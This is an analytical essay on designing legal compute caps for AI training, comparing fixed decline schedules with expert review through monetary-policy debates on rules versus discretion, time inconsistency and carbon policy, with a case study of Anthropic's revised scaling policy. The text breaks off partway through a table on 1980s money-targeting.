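# Fixed Schedules or Expert Review for AI Compute Caps: Lessons from Monetary Policy

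## What compute caps, rules and discretion are

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its supporters want to keep AI systems below a level of ability they consider dangerous, and they limit computation because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But researchers keep finding methods that get more out of the same computation, so a fixed cap permits stronger models each year, and the cap has to fall to hold ability roughly constant.

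Governments could write a compute cap's whole path into law at the start and follow it whatever happens, or they could appoint a body of experts to examine the evidence and reset the cap from time to time. Economists have argued over much the same choice since the 1930s in the "rules versus discretion" debate, over whether a central bank should manage a country's money by a rule fixed in advance or by its own judgement.

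### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These operations gradually adjust the model's internal values until its outputs fit the training data. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24 FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

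This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at that rate. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore occupy about 5,300 such chips for a week, and longer in practice, because real runs do not keep every chip at full speed.

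There is no agreed standard for which operations to count. Developers first "pre-train" a model on broad data and then refine it with further training. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because the fine-tuning that followed usually took only about 1 percent as much compute. The European Union's AI Act counts the cumulative total, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The wider count looks safer for a cap, because a developer could otherwise move as much work as it liked into the uncounted later stages. Below, "training compute" means the cumulative total.

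Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers find better model designs or training procedures. Only gains in algorithmic efficiency require lowering a cap. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a run of a given size, as Heim and Koessler point out, but they don't change the capability it yields.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If methods are three times as efficient as in the base year, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have achieved with the old methods. The efficiency figure depends on how performance is measured. New methods might cut the compute needed to reach a given prediction error by one factor and the compute needed to reach a given exam score by quite a different one. Researchers have not agreed on which measure to use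 or at what stage of a model's life to apply it. Partly for these reasons, Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 not to rely on effective compute for the time being.

They add that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but nobody can measure effective compute until the model exists. A cap therefore restrains effective compute indirectly, by limiting training compute, which an inspector can check in advance.

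### Why the cap has to fall

Write C(t) for the cap t years after the base year, A(t) for algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year, and E(t) for the most effective compute that the cap allows. By definition A(0) = 1, and

E(t) = C(t) × A(t).

In the base year, then, E(0) = C(0). To hold effective compute at that level, C(t) × A(t) must go on being equal to C(0), and dividing both sides by A(t) gives

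C(t) = C(0) / A(t).

The cap is inversely proportional to efficiency, so it halves when efficiency doubles. This follows from the definitions, and all the uncertainty is in A(t).

As a running example, suppose governments set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, a figure from a draft international agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their planners expect efficiency to triple each year. Then A(t) = 3^t, and the cap takes the following path.

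| Years after the start | Expected efficiency | Cap (FLOP) | Effective compute allowed (FLOP) | A100 chips for a one-week run at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 5,300 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 590 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^24 | 200 |

The cap halves about every seven and a half months. The last column shows that, as a side effect, inspectors must find smaller and smaller operations, from thousands of chips at first to a couple of hundred three years later.

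The yearly tripling of efficiency is an assumption, a little faster than the doubling every nine months that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports for language models. Small errors in the assumed rate compound. If efficiency quadruples each year while the cap follows its planned path, a developer at the cap has about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute after three years, more than twice what the planners meant to allow. If efficiency only doubles each year, the developer has about 3 × 10^23, and the law then forbids models weaker than those it allowed on the first day.

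The idea of a descending limit predates these numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at MIRI, called for one in March 2023 in *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, an essay in TIME. He wanted the largest computer clusters and training runs shut down, and a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use in training, which governments would lower over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. He did not say how fast it should come down or who should work out the rate.

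Constant effective compute is also a debatable choice of goal. Heim and Koessler, writing about thresholds in general, describe the growth of algorithmic efficiency as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. They argue that society may get better at defending itself, so that a model of a given ability does less harm later than it would now, and the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise. The argument about defenses is sound, but "upper limit" seems too strong. Their own list of things that may change includes the number of people willing and able to misuse AI, and if that number grew, holding risk steady would require the cap to fall faster than efficiency rises.

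### Caps and reporting thresholds

Laws already use training compute in a milder way, through reporting thresholds. Above such a threshold, extra legal duties apply, but training stays legal. The best-known example is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, and must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A developer that meets these duties may train with ten or a hundred times as much compute if it can pay for it. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require the EU to pass the whole law again.

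The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines use it as one criterion for a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In the running example, the cap falls below that threshold early in the third year. It would then forbid some training runs too small to meet the EU's compute criterion for a general-purpose model.

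President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it when he took office. California's legislature passed a bill that defined frontier models partly by their training compute, but the governor vetoed it.

A cap needs to be set more accurately than a reporting threshold. A threshold that is too low creates some unnecessary work for developers and regulators. A cap that is too low stops a harmless project, and one that is too high allows the very model it was meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, because it is only a crude proxy for risk. Their objection is therefore stronger against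 caps than against the thresholds they had in mind. A defender of caps can answer that testers can examine a model's capabilities only during or after training. If a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, a crude measure that can be applied before training may be more useful than a better one that has to wait.

No binding compute cap appears to be in force anywhere. News coverage up to 18 November 2026 shows voluntary commitments and proposals. In September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord has no legal force and no mechanism for holding a company liable, according to The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should"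 adopt the controls, so nobody could show that they had broken the accord.

A proposal to limit the pace of development also stalled. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be unachievable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful. They argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, though no state has enacted their proposal.

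### Simons and the case for rules

A central bank issues a country's currency and controls the reserves that commercial banks hold with it. It influences how much people spend by changing those reserves or the short-term interest rate at which banks borrow. It aims to influence inflation and employment but can set neither directly. Both respond to its decisions after a delay and by an amount nobody knows exactly.

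Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the classic case for binding such an institution. He wrote *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (Simons, 1936) during the Great Depression, when few people approved of recent monetary policy. His political concern was that a legislature that gives an authority discretion over money gives away some of its own lawmaking power, which he thought a democracy should do sparingly. He also had an economic concern, that firms cannot plan if they have to guess what the authority will do next. Every business venture then becomes largely, in his words, "a speculation on the future of monetary policy".

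Simons was most attracted to fixing the total quantity of money, meaning currency plus the deposits that people can withdraw on demand. A legislature could enact this directly, officials would need almost no judgement to administer it, and the public could understand it well enough to resent any tampering. He still declined to recommend it, because spending also depends on velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. If people hoard money one year and rush to spend it the next, the economy can swing from slump to boom while the quantity of money stays fixed. Simons also expected substitutes to appear. He presumed that earlier restrictions on bank notes had hastened the growth of bank deposits, which served the same purpose, and that a limit on deposits might do the same for something else.

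Simons settled on a second-best rule, instructing the government to keep a price index stable. He recognised that it set a goal without specifying how to reach it, so officials would still need a good deal of judgement, and that no price index was much easier to justify than the others. He nonetheless called it "infinitely better than no system at all". Given the state of banks and prices in 1936, he accepted that the authorities would have to manage money by discretion until the country could bring them under a rule.

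Historians read this mixture differently. *In Old Chicago* (2015) presents Simons as an advocate of stabilising the price level, while *A Reconsideration of the Doctrinal Foundations of Monetary Policy Rules* (2021) describes his preferred rule as fixing a policy instrument. Friedman and Bordo describe him as wavering between the two. The 1936 article partly supports each reading, because it treats the fixed quantity as the distant ideal and the price index as what might be achievable.

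Simons's reasons concerned predictability and the proper limits of delegated power. Later work, which Dellas and Tavlas trace from him through Kydland and Prescott in 1977, added the problem of time inconsistency, in which an authority has reason to abandon its best plan when the time comes to carry it out.

### From money to compute

A literature search found no published work that applies this debate to compute caps, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Heim and Koessler come close when they distinguish a threshold that regulators update from one that moves automatically, but their discussion of updating does not draw on monetary economics. The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called the White House meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference on the post-war economic order, but he was praising the meeting and had no theory of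 caps in mind. The inferences from money to compute in this and later sections are new and do not carry the economists' authority.

Total spending equals the quantity of money times its velocity, and effective compute equals training compute times algorithmic efficiency. In both cases, the law can control the first factor, but the second changes independently. Simons gave up on a fixed quantity of money for this reason, which is also a reason to distrust a compute cap that never changes.

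However, velocity rises and falls with the public mood, whereas algorithmic efficiency has mostly risen, though planners do not know how fast it will rise. A schedule that lowers the compute cap over time can allow for a steady rise in efficiency, but no fixed quantity of money can allow for waves of hoarding. On this point, the case for a schedule is stronger for compute than it was for money.

His fear of substitutes also applies to compute caps, which is less reassuring. Just as depositors found things that worked almost like money, developers could look for gains outside what the law counts as training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. In the running example, a 20-fold gain not counted under the cap would cancel more than two and a half years of decline.

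Simons also allowed an exception that an advocate of expert review might cite. He wrote that legislators cannot narrowly prescribe the work of health authorities and may wisely give them substantial discretion. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that diseases change and the right response depends on facts that no statute can foresee, while businesses do not base long-term contracts on quarantine orders. The hazard that a compute cap addresses also changes in ways that are hard to predict, but developers commit billions of dollars to data centres years ahead and would like to know what they will be allowed to run in them. The choice between a schedule and a review body depends largely on how one weighs those two facts.

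### Fixed paths, feedback rules and discretion

*Rules Versus Discretion*, an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes passive rules from active ones. A passive rule sets a fixed path, for example that the money supply grows by a fixed percentage each year, as Milton Friedman proposed in the 1950s. An active rule, or feedback rule, is a formula that sets policy based on current measurements, for example by requiring faster money growth when the economy turns down. Discretion means that the authority chooses whatever policy seems best each time.

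Suppose that one year into the running example, tests suggest that efficiency has quadrupled, when the planners had expected it to triple. A fixed decline schedule still lowers the cap to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and effective compute ends up a third above the intended level. A feedback rule that divides the original cap by measured efficiency lowers it to 2.5 × 10^23 and restores the target, provided that the tests are right. A review body with discretion may also choose 2.5 × 10^23. It may instead go lower if it suspects that companies have unpublished gains, or choose 3.3 × 10^23 if it distrusts the tests.

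A rule can therefore be flexible: the feedback rule responds to news as readily as a committee would, but its designers decide in advance how it will respond. They must choose the right measurement. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that stays an order of magnitude below the largest model yet trained, which makes sense for a filter meant to follow the industry. It would be absurd as a cap if the formula used only recent models. No new model could exceed the cap, so each update would cut the cap to a tenth of its previous value or less, regardless of any change in algorithms.

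Rules can also govern one part of a decision and leave another open. According to *A Reconsideration of the Doctrinal Foundations of Monetary Policy Rules*, Irving Fisher, an American economist of the generation before Simons, left the authorities substantial discretion over their instruments, whereas the Chicago economists wanted to constrain them. A treaty on Fisher's pattern might fix the permitted level of effective compute and let experts estimate efficiency. The experts would have no say over that level, but their estimate would determine the cap.

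Discretion does not have to be arbitrary either. The economist Lawrence Summers defended it in a 2013 debate by comparing a central bank to a doctor. As Dorn (2018) recounts, he wanted his own doctor "to be responsive to the medical condition" and cared less about whether the doctor was consistently predictable. The comparison favours discretion a little too much, since an economy cannot change central banks as easily as a patient can change doctors. But it does show that judgement may rest on evidence and training, and the law can set procedures for exercising it.

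The European Commission has discretion to amend the EU's 10^25 figure, but it must follow a detailed procedure. *Article 97* of the AI Act gives the Commission this power for five years from 1 August 2024, with automatic renewal unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Either of them may revoke the power at any time. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it acts, and the new figure takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and both together can shorten it.

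Such safeguards take time, and delay weakens a cap. In the running example, efficiency rises by about 32 percent in three months and 73 percent in six, so a new number would be out of date on the day it came into force unless the Commission had allowed for that growth in advance. The larger risk is that nobody changes the number at all. The figure is still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Commission received the power to change it. That may be right for a reporting threshold, which regulators can have reasons to raise as well as to lower. If it had been a cap and efficiency had tripled each year, leaving it unchanged for two years would have let effective compute grow ninefold.

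## Finding out whether a promised cap would be kept

A falling cap is a promise about later years, whoever sets the numbers. Governments make the promise before it requires them to give up much, and they have to keep it once developers can see what a larger training run would earn them. By then the original plan may no longer be the governments' best choice, a problem known as time inconsistency. Anyone designing a cap needs to know who would later want to relax it, and what developers will do in the meantime if they expect it to be relaxed.

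### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that a government can do worse by always choosing the best policy available at the time than by binding itself in advance. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would rather have no houses, but where dams and levees are worth their high cost once houses are built. If people were sure that the government would never build levees, sensible people would live elsewhere. But each of them knows that the government will protect them if he and others build there, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Building the levees is reasonable by that point, but the government ends up paying to protect houses that society didn't want there.

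Kydland and Prescott stress that the officials in this account understand the economy, want what the public wants and consider the whole future. Earlier arguments for rules, including Friedman's, relied on officials not knowing how strongly or how soon their actions would work. If Kydland and Prescott are right, even a perfect measurement of algorithmic efficiency would not make a promised cap believable.

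Their general version has two periods. The government sets policies p1 and p2, people make decisions x1 and x2, and S measures how well society does. People choose x1 with an eye to the p2 they expect. Write ∂S/∂p2 for the change in S per unit change in p2, with everything else held still. A government that waits until the second period treats x1 as settled and picks the p2 at which

∂S/∂p2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂p2) = 0.

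A government that fixes p2 at the start also takes account of its effect on x1, so it picks the p2 at which

∂S/∂p2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂p2) + (∂x1/∂p2)[∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)] = 0.

The two choices agree only if the added term is zero, which happens when either people's early decisions do not respond to the policy they expect or the response makes no difference to society. Neither condition holds in the flood plain example, where x1 is the number of houses and p2 is the levees. Under a compute cap, x1 could be the number of data centres that developers build, and p2 could be the level of the cap some years later.

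Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that adjusts a tax credit for business investment. Its economists estimate how firms invest, and the government sets the credit that looks best on that estimate. Firms then change their behaviour in response, and the economists estimate again. In one run the economy improved for two rounds and got worse after the third. It ended up much worse than it would have been under a fixed credit, by roughly the equivalent of missing every target by 10 percent. In another run the economy's swings grew with each round. Planners of a compute cap could make the same mistake. Suppose they use data gathered before any cap existed to estimate that efficiency triples each year. The cap itself may push researchers towards methods that need less compute, and efficiency may then rise faster than the estimate.

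### The inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott also applied their argument to inflation. Barro and Gordon (2019) developed it into the standard account in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, a reprint of their 1983 article. Workers and employers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, wages fall relative to the prices firms charge, so firms hire more people and output rises. A central bank can therefore raise output by causing inflation, but only if inflation is higher than people expected.

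A common textbook version gives the bank this loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

Loss = ½[(y − yn − k)² + aπ²], with y = yn + b(π − πe).

Here y is output, yn is its normal level, π is inflation, and πe is the inflation people expect. The bank wants output to exceed its normal level by k. The number a measures how much the bank dislikes inflation, and b measures how strongly surprise inflation raises output.

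Put the second equation into the first, and the loss becomes ½[(b(π − πe) − k)² + aπ²]. The bank takes πe as given, because wages are already fixed. It raises π until a little more inflation would do as much harm as good, which happens when

b[b(π − πe) − k] + aπ = 0, or π = (bk + b²πe)/(a + b²).

People understand this, so they expect the inflation the bank will choose. Setting πe equal to π gives π = bk/a. Inflation then surprises no one, so output stays at yn.

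With b = 1, k = 2 and a = 0.5, the bank's best choice when people expect no inflation is 2/1.5, or about 1.3 percent. If they expect 1.3 percent, it chooses 2.2, and if they expect 2.2, it chooses 2.8. The bank's choice matches what people expect only at 4 percent, where its loss is 6. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, output would be the same and its loss would be only 2. But if everybody believed a promise of zero, the bank would be tempted to choose 1.3 percent and cut its loss to about 0.7. So nobody believes the promise, and inflation is 4 percent with no gain in output. A bank that cares about its reputation in later years may resist the temptation to inflate, at least in part.

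### Who plays each part under a cap

| | Flood plain | Central banking | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Government | Central bank | Government or treaty body |
| Who acts on what they expect | Home builders | Workers and employers | AI developers and their investors |
| What they commit early | Houses | Wage agreements | Data centres |
| What tempts the promise-maker later | Saving the houses | Extra output | Stronger models from chips already in place |

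A compute cap is only partly like monetary policy. Inflation that everybody expects does not raise output, but a looser cap lets developers train stronger models whether or not they expected it. Developers who expected it gain more, because they will have the chips ready. Investors who fund data centres in the hope of a looser cap are in much the same position as people who build on a flood plain in the hope of levees, and they can also lobby for the cap to be loosened.

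### Two outcomes that confirm themselves

A small game with illustrative figures shows how this could happen. Relaxing the cap harms society by 10 through added risk. It benefits society by 4 if developers have no spare data-centre capacity, and by 14 if they have built some. The spare capacity costs developers 6 to build. It earns them 9 if the government relaxes the cap and nothing if it doesn't. The 14 includes this 9.

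| Outcome | Developers' profit on spare capacity | What the government counts when it decides | Total for society, including construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build, hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not build, relax | 0 | 4 − 10 = −6 | −6 |
| Build, hold | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Build, relax | 9 − 6 = 3 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 14 − 10 − 6 = −2 |

Developers' expectations about the cap are self-fulfilling. If they expect the government to hold the cap, they would lose 6 by building, so they don't build, and without spare capacity the government prefers to hold it. If they expect the government to relax the cap, they stand to make 3 by building, so they build, and the government then prefers to relax it.

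"Build, relax" leaves society 2 worse off than "do not build, hold", but relaxing is still the right decision once the data centres are built, because nobody can recover the 6 spent on construction by then. If the capacity had cost less than 4, relaxing would have been worthwhile from the start, and the original cap would have been the mistake.

The inflation model has a single outcome. For each extra point of inflation that people expect, the bank adds b²/(a + b²) of a point, or two-thirds in the example, so only one expected rate equals the rate the bank then chooses. Announcing zero inflation does not help unless the bank's incentives change. In the capacity game, an announcement can work without a change in incentives, even if developers do not fully believe it, because they gain from building only if they put the chance that the cap will be relaxed above two in three.

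That also makes the good outcome fragile. Suppose there are ten developers of equal size, and each one that builds adds 1 to the gain from relaxing the cap. The government is indifferent when six have built and relaxes the cap when seven have. A rumour that the cap will be relaxed could come true simply because seven developers built in response to it.

Unlike houses on a flood plain, spare chips can do other work. Suppose developers can earn 3 by running existing models on the chips if the cap stays. They will then build as soon as they think the cap is more likely than not to be relaxed. But relaxing the cap means giving up that 3, so the gain from doing so falls from 14 to 11, which is still enough to make the government relax it. If the other work is worth 5, the gain falls to 9 and the government keeps the cap however much developers have built. Idle capacity therefore puts pressure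 on a cap, and a country whose data centres are busy with other work may keep one fairly easily.

A falling cap also leaves chips without their original purpose, even if nobody speculates. In the running example, a developer that bought enough A100 chips for a one-week run at the initial cap would have some 5,000 of them to redeploy three years later. Companies already own enough chips for runs well above 10^24 FLOP, so some of the chips affected will have been bought before the government makes its promise. How hard the promise is to keep will depend on the demand for those chips in other uses.

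Kydland and Prescott's example suggests two remedies. People build on the flood plain because no law forbids it. The equivalent law for AI would limit data centres, so that the government doesn't have to rely on its own firmness later. This would remove the temptation to break its promise, but it would also stop a lot of harmless computing. The second remedy is to make levees hard to build, which a fixed rule could do. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives an example of a rule that allows no flood relief at all.

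Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate rules in general with a two-year delay, and make them hard to change except in emergencies. A two-year wait before any loosening would leave speculators with ageing chips and perhaps little of the 9 they had hoped for. The same wait before a tightening would be dangerous. If efficiency quadrupled each year while the cap assumed it would triple, effective compute would be almost 1.8 times its target before a correction took effect. A delay therefore suits a cap only if it applies to loosening alone.

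### Long-lived investment in carbon policy

Energy policy is a closer precedent than monetary policy, because power stations, like data centres, cost a great deal at the start and pay back over years. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were holding back from developing new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Helm, Hepburn and Mash made a similar argument about carbon taxes and emission permits in *Credible carbon policy* (2003). They argued that the problem arises because governments have several objectives, energy investment is irreversible, and a government can go back on the tax or the number of permits it announced.

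*The Committee on Climate Change*, by McGregor, Swales and Winning, describes why firms may doubt a promised carbon tax. A government announces a high tax to get firms to invest in renewable energy. Once they have, it has reason to cut the tax, perhaps to lower energy bills or to help industry compete. Firms expect this, so they invest too little in the first place. A companion working paper to the article by Helm and colleagues, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (2003), adds redistribution and winning elections to the government's motives. Both papers propose handing the decision to an independent body.

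In this account, doubt about the policy keeps firms from building something the policy needs, whereas doubt about a compute cap would lead them to build something that is not needed under the cap. Carbon policy has examples of that too. Hirth (2009), in *Governance under Time Inconsistency and Limited Credibility*, reported that German companies were planning or building about 30 coal-fired power plants, which would emit some 190 million tons of carbon dioxide a year for about 45 years. Chancellor Angela Merkel had proposed cutting Germany's emissions to two tons per person by 2050. By Hirth's reckoning, the new plants alone would exceed that target, and once they were built nobody could sensibly propose it any more. On that reasoning, the companies could rule out the target by building first, without persuading anyone that it was wrong.

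Economists disagree about whether a government would end up stricter or laxer than it promised. According to Hirth, the formal model that Helm and colleagues published later gives the opposite result from their verbal argument, with the government raising the carbon tax after firms have invested because it wants the revenue. Hirth disputes the reasoning, and in his own model governments become laxer if revenue matters little and higher taxes lead to more investment. His result seems the better guide for a compute cap, because a cap raises no money unless the government sells permits to train, so the main motive for tightening in the other model is missing.

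There is some evidence that belief in a cap matters separately from its level. The price of a permit to emit a ton of carbon dioxide in the European Union rose from below 10 euros in 2017 to about 80 euros in 2022, after two reforms. *Study finds political commitment in long-term climate policy key* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2024) attributes the rise partly to the tighter cap and partly to firmer political commitment to it. The reforms changed both at once, so the price alone cannot show how much each contributed. Still, anyone can look up a permit price and get a rough idea of whether traders think the cap will last. A compute cap without tradable permits would have no such price, but inspectors could check how many more chips and how much more electricity developers have ordered than they could use under the announced cap.

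### Whether officials would be tempted

Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, objected that the inflation model misdescribes central bankers. In his experience, they did not try to push output above its normal level. In the model this means k = 0, so inflation (π = bk/a) is zero even without a rule. Inflation fell in many rich countries during the 1980s, before most of them gave their central banks greater independence or new mandates. This is some support for his objection, because a bias caused by discretion itself should have lasted as long as the discretion did.

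Officials who set a compute cap may also not want stronger models than the cap allows, but in the capacity game they would still be tempted to relax it because data centres would otherwise stand idle. Once those data centres exist, even an official who was content with the cap at the start has to weigh a gain of 14 against a loss of 10. To be as free of temptation as Blinder's central banker, the official would have to give so little weight to investors' losses and the benefits of the forgone models that the gain stayed below 10 whatever developers had built. A specialist body with a narrow remit might come close to that.

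Elected governments probably would not keep a promised cap. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China, which is a concern about capability, not idle chips. Suppose this rivalry raises the gain from relaxing without spare capacity from 4 to 12. The government then relaxes whatever developers do, and "do not build, hold" is no longer a possible outcome. If the government felt the same way when it announced the cap, it never wanted the policy. Its problem is then not time inconsistency, and a better-designed promise will not solve it.

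### Anthropic's pledge to pause

No government has yet kept or broken a compute cap, so any test of this diagnosis has to use similar promises. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made such a promise in September 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

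Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In its place are a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, with an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

In the announcement explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said that more than two years of using it had taught the company a great deal about its benefits and shortcomings. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up "less safe". An executive told TIME that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing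 ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Semafor also reports that a board member preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Writers on commitment use the story to argue for binding oneself in advance, but the board member used it to argue against doing so, presumably because a fixed commitment cannot adapt to unforeseen dangers.

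Less friendly coverage focused on what the company had gained. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) notes that the company can now decide at its discretion whether to continue development. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026), a newsletter item, notes that Anthropic changed the policy as it secured $30 billion in new funding and was profiting from its programming tool, Claude Code. In terms of the capacity game, the company had built capacity. Investors who have put in billions expect new models, and a pause costs far more than it did in 2023. The timing fits this reading but does not prove it, since a growing company raises money whatever its safety policy.

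The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both rest on the fact that rivals did not slow down. This gave Anthropic reason to doubt that a pause would work, since stopping alone does little good if others train the same models a few months later. It also meant that Anthropic would lose more by pausing, since a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. A company that had come to doubt a pause would work and one that had only become less willing to accept those losses would have dropped the pledge at about the same time, and both could truthfully have given the same explanation.

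Time inconsistency in the strict sense requires that nothing unforeseen has happened. Kydland and Prescott allow for uncertainty by letting a plan depend on events that everybody can observe, so a plan may specify in advance what will happen if rivals press ahead. A dropped promise can usefully be judged by whether its makers would have written in the exception at the start if asked. Anthropic's case can be argued either way. The company says it had hoped for a consensus, which suggests that the lack of one was a disappointment. But competition among AI developers was already obvious in 2023, and a promise to pause has little value if it applies only when nobody else is racing.

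Outsiders could learn more from the direction of later changes. A developer that responds to information should sometimes tighten its policy too, when the news about risk is bad, even if tightening costs money. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so there are already changes to compare. Their frequency also shows how quickly the company can revise its policy, even if some of the changes are minor. If the company had adopted Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay for loosening its own rules, the pledge to pause would have bound it until February 2028.

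Unlike the pledge, a legal cap would bind all developers within a country, so none of them could argue that its domestic rivals were racing ahead. Governments that suspect one another would instead make that argument about rival countries. A government could make later changes to the cap easier to judge by publishing, when it sets the cap, what evidence would lead it to relax or tighten the limit. If it then relaxed the cap when none of that evidence had appeared, and just after developers had filled new buildings with chips, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that it had done so because of the chips.

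## Setting a fixed schedule of decline

The closest equivalent in monetary policy to a fixed schedule for compute caps is Milton Friedman's proposal to grow the money supply at a constant rate. A fixed schedule would make it harder for later officials to relax a cap. But the officials who set it would have to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency will grow over the whole period, and nobody could correct that estimate later without abandoning the schedule.

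### Friedman's constant growth rate

In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), Friedman proposed that the American money stock should grow by the same percentage every year, in booms and slumps alike. He counted currency plus deposits at commercial banks, and suggested a rate of 3 to 5 percent. Total spending, or money times velocity, also equals prices times output, so to a close approximation

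growth of money + growth of velocity = inflation + growth of output.

Output had been growing by a little over 3 percent a year, and velocity had been falling by about 1 percent. Money growth of roughly 4 percent would therefore keep prices stable, as long as velocity kept falling at that rate.

Friedman thought central bankers knew too little to improve on this policy, though he did not claim it was the best imaginable. In his data on American business cycles since 1870, money growth peaked 16 months before business activity on average, but the gap ranged from 6 to 29 months. A central bank that fights a slump may therefore feed the next boom. Friedman also wanted to protect the central bank from politicians, who would press it for easy money.

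He had already put the problem of ignorance in statistical terms in 1953. Let σx be the typical size of the swings in spending without any policy, σy the typical size of the swings that policy adds, and r the correlation between the two. The variance of the total is

σx² + σy² + 2rσxσy,

which is smaller than σx² only if r is below −σy/(2σx). If policy is as powerful as the swings it is meant to offset, r has to be below −0.5. A central bank that is right only slightly more often than it is wrong makes the economy less stable.

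This is a good argument against intervening when errors tend to cancel out, but under a compute cap they accumulate. If efficiency grows faster than planners expected, effective compute moves further from its target every year, and even a clumsy correction may be better than none. Friedman also said in 1968 that the exact growth rate of money mattered less than having a known rate. If money grows two percentage points too fast, prices rise by an extra 2 percent a year, and people can allow for that in their contracts. They have no comparable way to adjust to models that are more dangerous than lawmakers intended.

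### Three attempts to target money

Efficiency growth affects a compute cap much as velocity affects a money target, so the behaviour of velocity when central banks relied on it is relevant here. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve announced that it would control the growth of money and let interest rates move much more freely. It concentrated on M1, which is currency plus deposits that people can spend by cheque. In March 1980 the British government published its Medium-Term Financial Strategy, the closest monetary precedent for a falling cap. Its target ranges for growth in sterling M3, a broader measure that included savings deposits, fell by one percentage point a year for four years. West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had been announcing yearly targets since the end of 1974.

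| Country and period | Target growth of money (%) | Approximate actual growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980 | 4–6.5 | 7 |
| United States, 1981 | 3.5–6 | 2 |
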